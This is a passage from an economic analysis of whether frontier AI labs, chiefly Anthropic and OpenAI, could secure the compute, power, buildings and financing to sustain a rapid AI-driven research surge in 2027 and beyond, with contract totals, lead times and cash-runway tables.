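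Anthropic has also ordered more computing capacity on Google's TPU chips, but it is due between 2028 and 2031, too late to help a surge in 2027. The company estimates the cost at $125 to $150 billion, depending on prices, how much capacity arrives and how it uses the chips.

Leases make up much of the remaining pipeline. By June 30, 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). These leases start between 2026 and 2028. Anthropic told investors that its strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments", which means it commits to buildings first and chooses the AI chips, or accelerators, later.

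Some committed buildings may therefore have no chips on order. To use one in a surge, the lab would still have to find chips, but it would already have the space and power for them.

Published totals for all these commitments differ because they cover different dates and kinds of contract. Forlini added the TPU estimate to $417 billion of other commitments in the October prospectus, which gives $542 to $567 billion. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Kahn's figure includes the full $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, although either side could end those agreements long before Anthropic had spent that much.

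*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports a total of $895.4 billion, from a November 2 amendment, for purchases and leases that Anthropic signed before and after September 30, including the autumn's new deals. The $900.9 billion figure updates that total. Adding the TPU order, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of obligations, would bring the sum above $1 trillion.

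### OpenAI's gigawatts

Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in April that it expected its computing capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the "low-double-digit range", which Epoch AI dates to 2027. OpenAI expects to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030.

Much of this capacity is under contract. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had secured more than 10 gigawatts in the United States, over 3 of them in the previous 90 days. The Decoder adds that 2 gigawatts came from Amazon. "Secured" means contracted, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), and most of the capacity was not yet running. At about the same time, Epoch AI estimated that the most advanced of OpenAI's seven Stargate sites, in Abilene, Texas, was operating at 0.6 gigawatts. Planned capacity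 for all seven sites totaled more than 9 gigawatts.

The later deals run further out. In August, OpenAI agreed to develop about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at a campus in Ohio, in stages through 2032, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). This is probably the 10-gigawatt campus in Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, since cooling and other equipment also use part of a campus's power.

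### How much a lab would grow without signing anything

Gigawatts understate how much computing a new data centre adds, because newer chips do more work per watt. On Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI had about 0.64 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2024. The 1.3 gigawatts that it added in 2025 brought about 1.35 million, or 1.04 million per gigawatt. Each new gigawatt therefore did about 1.6 times as much computing as an old one. If that ratio holds,

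computing power afterwards ÷ before = 1 + 1.6 × gigawatts added ÷ gigawatts at the start

In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The table starts both labs at 5.5 gigawatts. For OpenAI, it then uses 12 gigawatts, which is Epoch AI's reading of "low double digits". For Anthropic, it uses 7.5 gigawatts, the middle of the 7 to 8 that OpenAI's memo estimated Anthropic would have by the end of 2027.

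| Case | Gigawatts at the end of 2027 | Growth in computing power during 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI meets its plan | 12 | 2.9 times |
| OpenAI gets half the planned addition | 8.75 | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic, as OpenAI forecast in April | 7.5 | 1.6 times |

The first row overstates capacity for a lab that signs no new contracts. OpenAI's American contracts totaled a little over 10 gigawatts in April, and some of that capacity will come online after 2027, so reaching 12 would probably have required more contracts.

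The figure in the third row is probably too low. It comes from OpenAI, a rival, which wrote the memo before Anthropic made any of its deals with SpaceXAI. In the same week as the memo, Anthropic announced an agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom that should provide about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 onwards. OpenAI may not have counted that agreement.

Anthropic's payments offer a rough check. The $70.7 billion due in the year after September is 1.8 times the annual pace of its third-quarter compute spending. If spending rose steadily from that pace, it would be about 2.6 times as high by the end of the year. Spending was already above the quarter's average by the end of September, so the growth from there would be smaller. But half of the third-quarter money went on expensive short-term compute, and a dollar buys more chips under a long contract. If the $70.7 billion leaves out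 the SpaceXAI months that either side can cancel, Anthropic will spend more than that even without signing new contracts.

A reasonable guess is that either lab's computing power would roughly double in a year on contracts it had already signed. That is slower than the growth of OpenAI's fleet, which expanded about fourfold in each of the previous two years. But it is still a large departure from the theoretical models, which hold hardware fixed.

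The effect on research would depend on how many of the new chips went to it. Research accounted for 73% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. If the fleet doubled and research received all the new capacity, research compute would grow 2.4-fold. At Davidson and Houlden's median values, this would make research about two-thirds faster. But customers would get no additional chips that year, and Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve.

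Anthropic also did not order this capacity with a surge in mind. According to EconoTimes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. The company says it has underestimated its compute needs before. Much of the capacity arriving in 2027 may therefore go to customers who are already waiting for it.

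### How long a new order takes

For capacity that nobody has ordered yet, the important number is the lead time, the time between placing an order and being able to use what it buys. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic obtains its compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. The dates of particular deals are broadly consistent with this:

| Agreement | Date | First capacity due | Wait |
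|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with SpaceX, for a running data centre | May 2026 | May 2026 | Weeks |
| Anthropic with Google and Broadcom, 3.5 gigawatts | April 2026 | 2027 | 9 months or more |
| Anthropic with Microsoft | November 2025 | November 2026 | 12 months |
| Anthropic's further TPU order | By October 2026 | 2028 | 14 months or more |

These dates are for finished capacity, so they already include the time suppliers need for chips, buildings and power. They cover only the first deliveries, and the last of the TPUs will not arrive until 2031.

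A developer can order chips while the builders are still at work, so the separate lead times overlap instead of adding up:

total wait = the longest of the waits for chips, building and power + installation

If the chips take 12 months, the building 24 and the power 30, the lab waits 30 months plus installation time. Getting the chips six months sooner would not shorten the wait. A lab that already has an empty building with power, which Anthropic's strategy is meant to provide, waits only for the chips.

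#### Chips and memory

An AI chip consists of a processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which the manufacturer joins in a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity delays the finished chip, and Li and Bye consider memory the bottleneck.

One lab's order can't quickly raise that limit, because new factories take years to build. To get delivery within the year, the lab would mostly have to take chips, packaging slots or memory from another buyer. That buyer might be a cloud company with its own contract, so the lab would have to pay a very high price or find a supplier willing to disappoint a large customer.

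Installing the chips is comparatively quick. CoreWeave told investors in May 2025 that it needed about three months to start earning revenue from new hardware, and by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks, according to Epoch AI.

#### Buildings

Data centres typically take 18 to 36 months from ground-breaking to full operation, according to FutureSearch (2026). Large sites open in stages, so a lab can start using the first building while the others are under construction. Before the Abilene site reached its planned 1.2 gigawatts, it was running at half a gigawatt or more and OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 there. A surge could use such partial openings, but the strong surges in Davidson and Houlden's simulation deliver most of their gains in less than 18 months.

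#### Power

Electricity can take longest. Plans for Project Camellia, an OpenAI development in Georgia, call for buying 3.2 gigawatts from the utility Georgia Power. Radar Digital reports that the power will come in phases between 2028 and 2032, if permits, financing and construction go to plan. Even a contract signed in November 2026 would thus supply nothing for more than a year, and the full amount only after five or six years. Georgia Power can also reduce the supply by up to 1 gigawatt, nearly a third of the total, when demand on its grid is high. A lab could handle brief reductions by pausing experiments.

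Some of Anthropic's planned sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas. On-site generation can avoid the wait for a large grid connection, but the opening date then depends on when the gas turbines arrive. It also requires a long commitment from the customer. Some of Anthropic's power and data centre arrangements run for 20 years. Under these, Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, and there is no cap on the fuel costs it has to cover. A surge of a few months would not justify a 20-year commitment, so the lab would need to expect a use for the power long afterwards.

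The developer or cloud company, rather than the lab, usually signs the long-term contract to buy electricity (the power purchase agreement), as under Anthropic Direct. It recovers the cost through what it charges the lab. Anthropic still bears some of the risk because it has guaranteed up to $500 million of one American data centre provider's power contract, according to Global Data Center Hub.

OpenAI is moving toward dealing with utilities directly. It plans to own and operate some of its future campuses, and in November it promised to pay their full energy and infrastructure costs. For most new capacity, though, a lab trying to expand quickly would depend on another company to negotiate with the utility. The lab could offer money to encourage a deal but could not negotiate it itself.

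### Surges of months and surges of years

In Davidson and Houlden's median run, a lab that ordered chips on the first day and waited 12 months for them would make between four and five years' worth of progress without them. The order would still be worth placing, because the surge would still be under way when the chips arrived.

New orders matter somewhat more when a shortage of experiments holds research back. With the ceiling of 2.8 calculated earlier, three years' worth of progress takes at least 21 months, and doubling the chips for experiments roughly doubles the speed. An order that doubled them after 12 months would shorten the last nine months to four and a half, and one that arrived after 18 months would shorten the last three to one and a half. Even then, most of the progress would come from chips the lab had or was already expecting.

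Over several years, though, Anthropic's signed contracts would fall well short of supporting fourfold annual growth in computing power. Its obligations between October 2027 and the end of 2030 total $381 billion, or about $117 billion a year, three times the pace of the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that continues, the contracts would give Anthropic roughly six times as much computing power by mid-2029 as it had in the third quarter of 2026. Fourfold annual growth would give it more than 40 times as much.

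A surge that was still accelerating in 2029 could make up the difference with better software. If AI efficiency were improving tenfold a year, software progress could close a gap of that size in less than a year. The lab would need new orders if its software gains had faded by then, leaving hardware as the main source of further progress. It would also need them if its research depended on frontier-scale experiments, because better software would not increase the number of those experiments it could run.

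To have additional chips in month 18, the lab has to order them between the first day and month six, when it may not yet be able to tell whether the surge will fizzle. A cautious lab would order early and accept that it might not need all the chips for research. It could use the rest to serve customers, which would reduce the cost of ordering too many.

### Renting a cluster that is already running

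A lab can avoid nearly all of these waits by taking over chips that another company has already installed. Verdict reports that Anthropic did this in May 2026 with Colossus 1, which gave it more than 300 megawatts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) cites a securities filing saying the capacity would ramp up during May and June, so Anthropic had the full amount within about two months.

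Colossus 1 increased Anthropic's December 2025 fleet by nearly a quarter. An order for new chips could not have added that much compute in two months. If a research surge peaked within five months, a deal like this for existing compute would be the only outside purchase to arrive in time to matter much.

It depended on unusual circumstances. SpaceX could spare a large AI cluster because its own lab was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026). Few companies own a cluster of that size, and most that own one need it for their own products or have promised it to customers.

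Such deals are also now small relative to the labs' capacity. Another 300 megawatts would add only 5 or 6% to a lab with 5.5 gigawatts, and doubling its power would take about 18 data centres like Colossus 1. SpaceX might eventually have that much to offer. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*, it plans 10 gigawatts of new compute in 2027 alone. If SpaceX came close to that and rented much of it out, a lab could sign for a very large amount of capacity shortly before it was ready. SpaceX would already have gone through the long wait, after ordering the chips without knowing who would use them.

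#### Outbidding other users

A lab could also get chips in smaller lots from the many companies that use AI computing but don't develop frontier models. Their computing was probably more than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. It serves smaller developers, openly available models, advertising systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics, among other uses.

There is still a lot of this capacity. If the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 tripled during 2026, as Epoch AI expects, there would now be about 48 million. If OpenAI and Anthropic both quadrupled their fleets, they would together have 12 million, leaving 36 million elsewhere. To double its computing power, a lab with 5 million would need about one in seven of those 36 million.

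The lab could afford to pay more than most other users, since Anthropic's serving chips bring in several dollars for each dollar they cost. But many of those users have multi-year contracts, and a cloud company can't end them because somebody else offers more. The lab would have to wait for contracts to expire or persuade thousands of customers to sublet their capacity. Its purchases would also drive up the price, probably by more than the 30% rise of early 2026.

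Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, but that figure may overstate how much compute is available quickly. The original SpaceX agreement, at $1.25 billion a month, would have cost $3.75 billion over the quarter. If Anthropic counts that agreement as short-term, it spent only about $1.25 billion on other short-term compute, or an eighth of its compute bill.

This reserve will also shrink. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading labs start with a fifth of the world's AI computing and quadruple their computing every year while the world's total triples. They would have two-fifths of the total after two and a half years and about four-fifths after five. A lab that began a surge in 2027 could still outbid other users, but one that began in 2030 might find few left to outbid.

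### Late deliveries and suppliers with needs of their own

The estimate that a lab's computing power would double in a year assumes on-time delivery, and some suppliers are already late. In late October, Sean notes, Microsoft told investors that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft began the following month. If Microsoft fails to deliver a block of capacity, Anthropic can cancel that block and save money, but a lab in the middle of a surge would want the chips.

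OpenAI has also had setbacks. According to The Decoder, an expansion in Texas fell through, and OpenAI paused a project in Britain because of high energy costs and dropped a site in Norway. Then, in the American elections of November 3, candidates who favor restrictions on data centres won races in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, all of which matter to OpenAI's plans. Radar Digital, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's executives met the next day to discuss whether to revise their expectations for 2027. They announced no cuts. Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026) reports that the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said two days later that the expansion would go ahead. Friar is preparing the company to sell shares and could hardly have said otherwise, so her statement is weak evidence about when the capacity will arrive.

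FutureSearch has the lowest forecast, projecting that OpenAI will have only about 2.2 gigawatts in operation at the end of 2027. This is hard to believe, because OpenAI already had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. FutureSearch seems to have counted mainly the Stargate sites and left out much of the capacity OpenAI rents elsewhere. Its reason for expecting slow growth is more convincing than its figure, since sites that OpenAI announces in 2026 have little time to open before the end of 2027 if each takes 18 to 36 months.

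Suppose scheduled deliveries would steadily double a lab's chips over 12 months. Five months into the surge, the lab would have 42% more chips than at the start, or 17% more if every delivery came three months late. At Davidson and Houlden's medians, the extra chips would make research 23% faster without the delay and 9% faster with it. The initial jump in their simulation makes software progress eight times as fast, so the delay would barely change the outcome. The delay would matter more if experiments were the bottleneck, because the initial jump would be much smaller and research would then speed up roughly in proportion to the chips, by 42% or 17%.

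Suppliers could also choose to keep capacity for themselves. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs". A cloud company could do this without breaking a contract. If a shipment of chips were smaller than planned, the company could fill its own data halls first and deliver to Anthropic as late as the contract allowed. Suppliers would be most tempted to do this during a surge, when each chip would be worth more to every lab that had learned to use AI researchers.

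The cloud companies also have a reason to deliver. Sean points out that a minimum commitment becomes revenue only when they hand over the capacity. Amazon's contract with Anthropic makes up about 19% of the roughly $578 billion of future business that its cloud division reported at the end of September, so withholding chips on a large scale would be expensive for Amazon.

SpaceXAI has more freedom because it could legally take its chips back. If it gave notice as soon as the first of the two fixed periods ended in January, Anthropic would lose that capacity in April and could lose the rest by June. That would be about the worst time if a surge began at the New Year and peaked in May or June. At $3.1 billion a month, the chips would account for more than half of Anthropic's compute bill if its other spending stayed near its third-quarter level. They would provide a smaller share of its computing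 power, because capacity on short commitments costs more.

SpaceX would give up about $37 billion a year in rent by doing this, and would have to believe its own lab could make better use of the chips. That seems unlikely while SpaceXAI trails the leaders, but it would become more likely if its researchers learned how Anthropic's surge worked and needed only more chips to start their own.

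## Whether cash, revenue and existing loans could pay for a surge

After selling shares in November 2026, Anthropic had enough money to pay for its computing and staff for nearly two years without any revenue. In the economic models, strong surges produce several years of progress within 7 to 21 months, so Anthropic's money would probably last through one. OpenAI depends much more on investors, and the labs inside Google, Meta and SpaceX depend on what their parent companies can spare.

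### The money Anthropic has

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, based on a prospectus whose accounts, Rijo notes, ran only to June 30. The total had barely changed by September 30. Anthropic then held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, or $131.9 billion altogether, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026), a brief report on a Chinese financial news site. Nolan's figure of $146.6 billion is higher because it includes a credit line that Anthropic could still draw on.

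Most of this money came from investors. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, so it had used up only about $10 billion of what investors gave it. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, points out that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves at the end of June.

Anthropic then received $91.6 billion from its public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares at the same price, both before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Adding these amounts to the September balance nearly doubles it, to $249.5 billion.

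The private buyers were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, the memory maker Micron and an arm of TSMC. All sell computing power, chips or chip components. A surge that began now could run on cash in hand, but about a tenth of that cash came from the computing industry a few weeks ago.

### The bills for the first year

Anthropic expects $70.7 billion of purchase and lease obligations to fall due in the 12 months after September 30. It matters a lot whether that total includes the cancellable agreements with SpaceXAI, which will cost about $37 billion a year at full delivery.

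The $70.7 billion seems to include SpaceXAI's bills only up to the earliest dates Anthropic could leave. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that compares companies' filings, breaks down a slightly earlier total of $69.8 billion. About $45.8 billion is for longer-term commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom and others. Another $4.3 billion is for deals that depend on a condition or include a right to terminate, which leaves $19.7 billion.

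*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives early April and the end of May 2027 as the earliest exit dates for the two SpaceXAI agreements. If the agreements are about equal in size, paying for both from October until those dates would cost around $20 billion. The remainder is so close to this amount that it is probably SpaceXAI's.

A lab in a surge would want to keep the chips. Keeping them through September 2027 would add roughly $15 billion and bring the year's computing bill to about $86 billion.

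Anthropic also has to pay its staff and other costs. Its operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, of which Sacra attributes $9.9 billion to compute and infrastructure. Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15% implies that another $3.1 billion was stock-based pay and donation charges, which use no cash. The remaining costs were about $4.6 billion, or $18 billion a year.

The first year would therefore cost about $104 billion. Spending would then rise to about $173 billion a year, or $14.4 billion a month, from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic's contracts average $117 billion a year over that period, and SpaceXAI's chips and the other costs would make up the rest.

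### How long the money would last

If the money lasts more than a year, the runway is

months = 12 + (cash − first-year shortfall) ÷ later monthly shortfall

A shortfall is costs minus sales. If sales stop completely, the first year uses up $104 billion and leaves $145 billion. The remaining money lasts another ten months at $14.4 billion a month, for a runway of 22 months. The table measures runway from October 1, 2026, and includes the November money as if Anthropic already had it.

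| Sales | Without the November money | With it | With it, and leaving SpaceXAI as early as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the third-quarter level ($17 billion a quarter) | 23 months | 36 months | Over 50 months |
| Halve | 17 months | 27 months | 35 months |
| Stop | 14 months | 22 months | 26 months |

Sales would stop if Anthropic gave every serving chip to its researchers, or if all its customers left. Neither is likely, but contracts guarantee very little of its revenue. Kahn reports that in June customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which is less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate.

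The top row is pessimistic for a company whose sales grew 47% in the third quarter alone. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic would take in $81.7 billion over the following four quarters if growth kept slowing, and $193.6 billion if it continued at the third-quarter pace. The lower figure would fall about $23 billion short of the first year's costs, and Anthropic's cash could cover that gap ten times over. The higher figure would exceed those costs by nearly $90 billion.

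But no board would let the cash run down to nothing. If Anthropic's directors insisted on keeping enough cash to cover a year of bills, they would reach that minimum after ten months without sales, instead of running out after 22. Ten months is still twice as long as Davidson and Houlden's simulated surge takes to peak.

#### What the calculation leaves out

The largest omission is any new computing Anthropic might buy for the surge. An extra $5 billion a month would rent about 2 million H100-equivalents at twice the usual price, if that many were available. That is more than its whole fleet at the end of 2025. Anthropic's money would then last 19 months if sales halved and 16 months if they stopped. In the first year of a surge, it would probably run out of chips to buy before it ran out of money.

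The table also leaves out the further TPU order of $125 to $150 billion, which barely affects the short runways because deliveries start in 2028. If the payments were spread evenly from 2028 through 2031, they would shorten the 36-month runway to about 31 months.

Some other omitted items would leave Anthropic with more money. At 3% interest, $250 billion would earn $7.5 billion a year. Some costs would also fall along with sales, including what Anthropic pays cloud companies for selling Claude. Taxes, the banks' fees for the share sale and any debts that come due are also omitted, and they would leave Anthropic with less.

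The least certain number is the $117 billion a year after September 2027. It is an average over more than three years, and the actual payments probably start lower and grow, which would lengthen most of the runways. But some of the bills depend on suppliers delivering capacity, so a longer runway could simply mean that Anthropic had fewer chips than it expected.

### Why Anthropic made a loss in the third quarter

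Anthropic isn't using up its savings, even though it had an operating loss of $567 million. The company attributed the loss to the $5 billion of short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, Rijo reports. The donation charges used no cash, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. Mowshowitz gives $3.9 billion for the first half, which leaves about $2.7 billion for the third quarter.

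Anthropic had to pay for the short-term compute, and probably bought most or all of it from SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors notes that an unnamed customer paid SpaceX $5.03 billion in the same quarter, and that Bloomberg has identified the customer as Anthropic. If that payment was for the short-term compute, Anthropic bought almost no other compute at short notice.

Anthropic has not said how large a premium it paid. If it paid double the price of its long contracts, the premium was $2.5 billion, more than four times the operating loss. Buying the same amount again in a surge would make the next quarter's accounts look much worse but use only 2% of Anthropic's cash.

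### Financing that depends on conditions

Anthropic can also draw on money its suppliers have promised, but only under certain conditions. Zinner describes agreements with Google and Amazon worth up to $35 billion in total.

Google agreed in March to provide up to $20 billion, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. To draw the money, Anthropic has to satisfy conditions in some of its computing contracts with other companies and meet targets for its revenue over the previous 12 months. Anthropic says it has always exceeded these targets, and it had drawn nothing by the end of June. The amount falls by up to $10 billion if Google used its option to buy shares alongside the public offering. Google may have done so, since it was one of the private buyers in November.

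If Anthropic moved half of its serving chips to research and lost half its sales, within months it would start to miss the revenue targets tied to Google's payments. Google could then postpone the payments when Anthropic most needed them. The targets are based on revenue over the previous year, so a brief fall in sales might not matter.

Amazon has promised up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each tied to a milestone for computing capacity. Zinner describes these as milestones for Anthropic to meet. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes them as deliveries Amazon has to make, and says the facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, which would be in May 2029. Either way, the money arrives along with chips, so it could help pay for a growing fleet but would not help Anthropic if Amazon's deliveries were late.

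Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When these come due, Amazon can recover the money by paying Anthropic less under some of their commercial agreements, instead of collecting cash. Broadcom provides another credit line, but Anthropic can use it only to pay rent on Broadcom equipment.

None of this would make much difference to a surge. If Anthropic could draw all $35 billion, it would gain less than two and a half months at the later spending rate, or less than two months if Google's part had shrunk by $10 billion.

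### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

Borrowing matters more for new capacity than for current bills. In August 2026, Epoch AI traced how investors had lent nearly $50 billion for a building program that Anthropic announced in November 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion at the time of the announcement, and lenders assembled much of the money before its sales rose sharply. Epoch AI therefore treats the program as a good test of whether investors will lend against revenue that an AI company doesn't have yet.

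The largest loan is for AI XPV Platform, a company set up solely to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic. Investors led by the asset manager Apollo's funds committed $34.5 billion to it. Anthropic's lease payments over five years cover the interest and repay the loan. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money by having the systems sold or leased to somebody else.

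Lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out about $24 billion by the summer of 2027. Staging the payments protects the lenders, because the amount they have lent never greatly exceeds the value of the equipment they could sell. It also means Anthropic can't use the undrawn part of the loan for other chips or salaries. Anthropic's lease payments are already counted among its obligations, so adding the loan to its cash would overstate its runway.

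#### What Broadcom's promise is worth

Broadcom helps Google make TPUs and earns more when labs use more of them. It agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic defaults. Broadcom could first take over the lease or arrange a sale of the systems, and would then pay the protected lenders whatever they were still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
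|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes | First |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | First |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

The gap of 2.75 percentage points between the A2 and B rates overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because A2 lenders are also repaid first. On $24 billion, the whole gap comes to $660 million a year. Anthropic could easily have paid the higher rate, since that is less than 2% of what it now spends on compute.

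How much a lab can borrow matters more than the interest rate. Investors lent only $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, and nobody knows whether they would have lent another $30 billion at 8.5% or any other rate. A lab that tried to finance a surge without a supplier's help would face the same uncertainty.

#### The buildings

Anthropic also needed data centres for the chips. Investors lent $15.2 billion for data centres at five sites, with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. At each site, a separate company borrows the money and owns the building. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the building and leases the space to Anthropic.

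Google provides the backstop in case Fluidstack stops paying rent. At the Lake Mariner site, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment toward the debt. In return, it received rights to buy shares in the site's developer, TeraWulf. The site's loan still carries 7.75% interest. Epoch AI thinks lenders charge this much because construction could run late and Google's backstop has limits. Epoch AI can't tell how high the rate would have been without Google.

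The two kinds of loan together suggest that a gigawatt of new capacity costs up to $45 billion, with chips making up about three-quarters of that. Buying another 5.5 gigawatts outright would cost a lab roughly $250 billion, which is about as much as Anthropic has in total.

Leasing spreads that cost out. If Anthropic's payments cover the whole $34.5 billion over five years at an average interest rate of 6%, they come to about $8.2 billion a year. With $100 billion, Anthropic could buy fewer than three such sets of chips, or pay the first year's rent on 12. If the surge lasted only a year, Anthropic would pay less than a quarter of the chips' price during the surge and owe the rest whether or not it succeeded.

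#### Would lenders keep up?

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier labs' computing. Labs don't have to raise the full cost themselves, because lenders will accept a lab's long-term promise to pay, especially when a financially stronger company backs part of it. Anthropic's annualized revenue also rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May, which should support much larger loans. Broadcom has since backed another chip deal for Anthropic, worth $63 billion.

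The conclusion seems right for the next year or so, though it rests on evidence from one lab during the best months in its history. It would be much less secure if Anthropic's sales fell sharply, because lenders are counting on its future revenue. If a lab gave up customers to speed up research, its lenders would have to trust that the research would pay off later.

Suppliers can also take on only so much risk. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone describe the first deal as the start of a program for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, the program would need nearly $700 billion of debt. If Broadcom covered the same proportion of the risk, its share would be about $580 billion. Lenders would need Broadcom's money if several labs got into trouble at once, and they would have to ask whether it could pay that much.

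Financing showed some signs of strain by the autumn. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on October 25 that lenders had almost stopped funding companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centres. Musk rents out chips in competition with many of those companies, so he is not a neutral source. But Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that contracted capacity could arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all if its suppliers lost their financing.

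Cape Fear Advisors reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, almost a quarter of the total, depend on such conditions or carry a right to terminate. For instance, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's agreement with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building. Only 2% of the $213.8 billion is due before October 2027. A credit squeeze would therefore have little effect on a surge in the first half of 2027, but it could leave a surge still running in 2028 without much of the hardware Anthropic expects.

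Loans also take time to arrange. Anthropic announced its program in November 2025, and the money will still be arriving in the summer of 2027. Even if lenders agreed on the first day, a surge that peaked after five months would be past its peak before most of the borrowed money had been spent on chips that were up and running.

### OpenAI needs its investors

OpenAI has much less room to give up sales. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' summary of the accounts, but about $40 billion of that came from non-operating charges, such as changes in the value of securities it had issued. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue that year, while Anthropic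 spent $1.03 in the third quarter of 2026.

OpenAI's revenue has grown since then, but so have its costs, and its compute spending was due to reach about $50 billion in 2026. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion in July. Anthropic had already passed $47 billion in May, which leaves at most about $53 billion for OpenAI, and probably less. OpenAI's annualized revenue was only a little over $25 billion in February, so compute alone would probably take most or all of its revenue for the whole year.

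Investors, lenders or suppliers therefore have to cover much of the rest. If OpenAI stopped selling, every $10 billion it has in the bank would pay for 2.4 months of compute at $50 billion a year. To last 22 months, as Anthropic could, OpenAI would need more than $90 billion for compute alone, and more if its fleet kept growing.

OpenAI could still pay for a short surge if it kept most of its customers. Copying a lab that turned customers away would be much harder, because lower sales would increase the amount OpenAI had to raise and give investors a reason to hesitate. It might also have to raise the money privately. Brookhart and colleagues mention reports that it had put off its own public offering until 2027.

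About half of OpenAI's 2025 costs went to Microsoft, which also owns part of the company. Microsoft might therefore accept late payment rather than let OpenAI fail, but it would then be financing the surge.

### Labs with a parent company

Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI can pay for a surge without a funding round. Each lab's parent company can move money from advertising, cloud computing or satellites to the lab in days if its managers agree. The lab doesn't need customers of its own, so it could use all its chips for research and the parent would still have an income.

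However, all three parent companies already spend nearly all the cash their businesses generate, or more, mainly because they are building so many data centres. Extra spending on a surge would have to come from savings, borrowing or cuts to something else the company had planned to build. Google and Meta can probably borrow more cheaply than any independent lab, so for them paying for a surge is more a question of priorities than of survival.

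Google has also financed Anthropic, one of DeepMind's main competitors. It bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in the spring and more in November, and it has promised further financing and backed the rent on Anthropic's data centres. If DeepMind began a surge, Google could not easily get this money back, though it might be able to postpone some of what it has not yet paid.

SpaceX has the most awkward choice, between supplying chips to Anthropic and using them for its own research. Its revenue in the third quarter was $14.6 billion, and 34.5% came from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Once SpaceX delivers all the promised chips, Anthropic will pay it about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as all its other customers combined paid in the third quarter. If SpaceX took the chips back for a surge in its own lab, it would lose about half its revenue just as its research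 costs rose.

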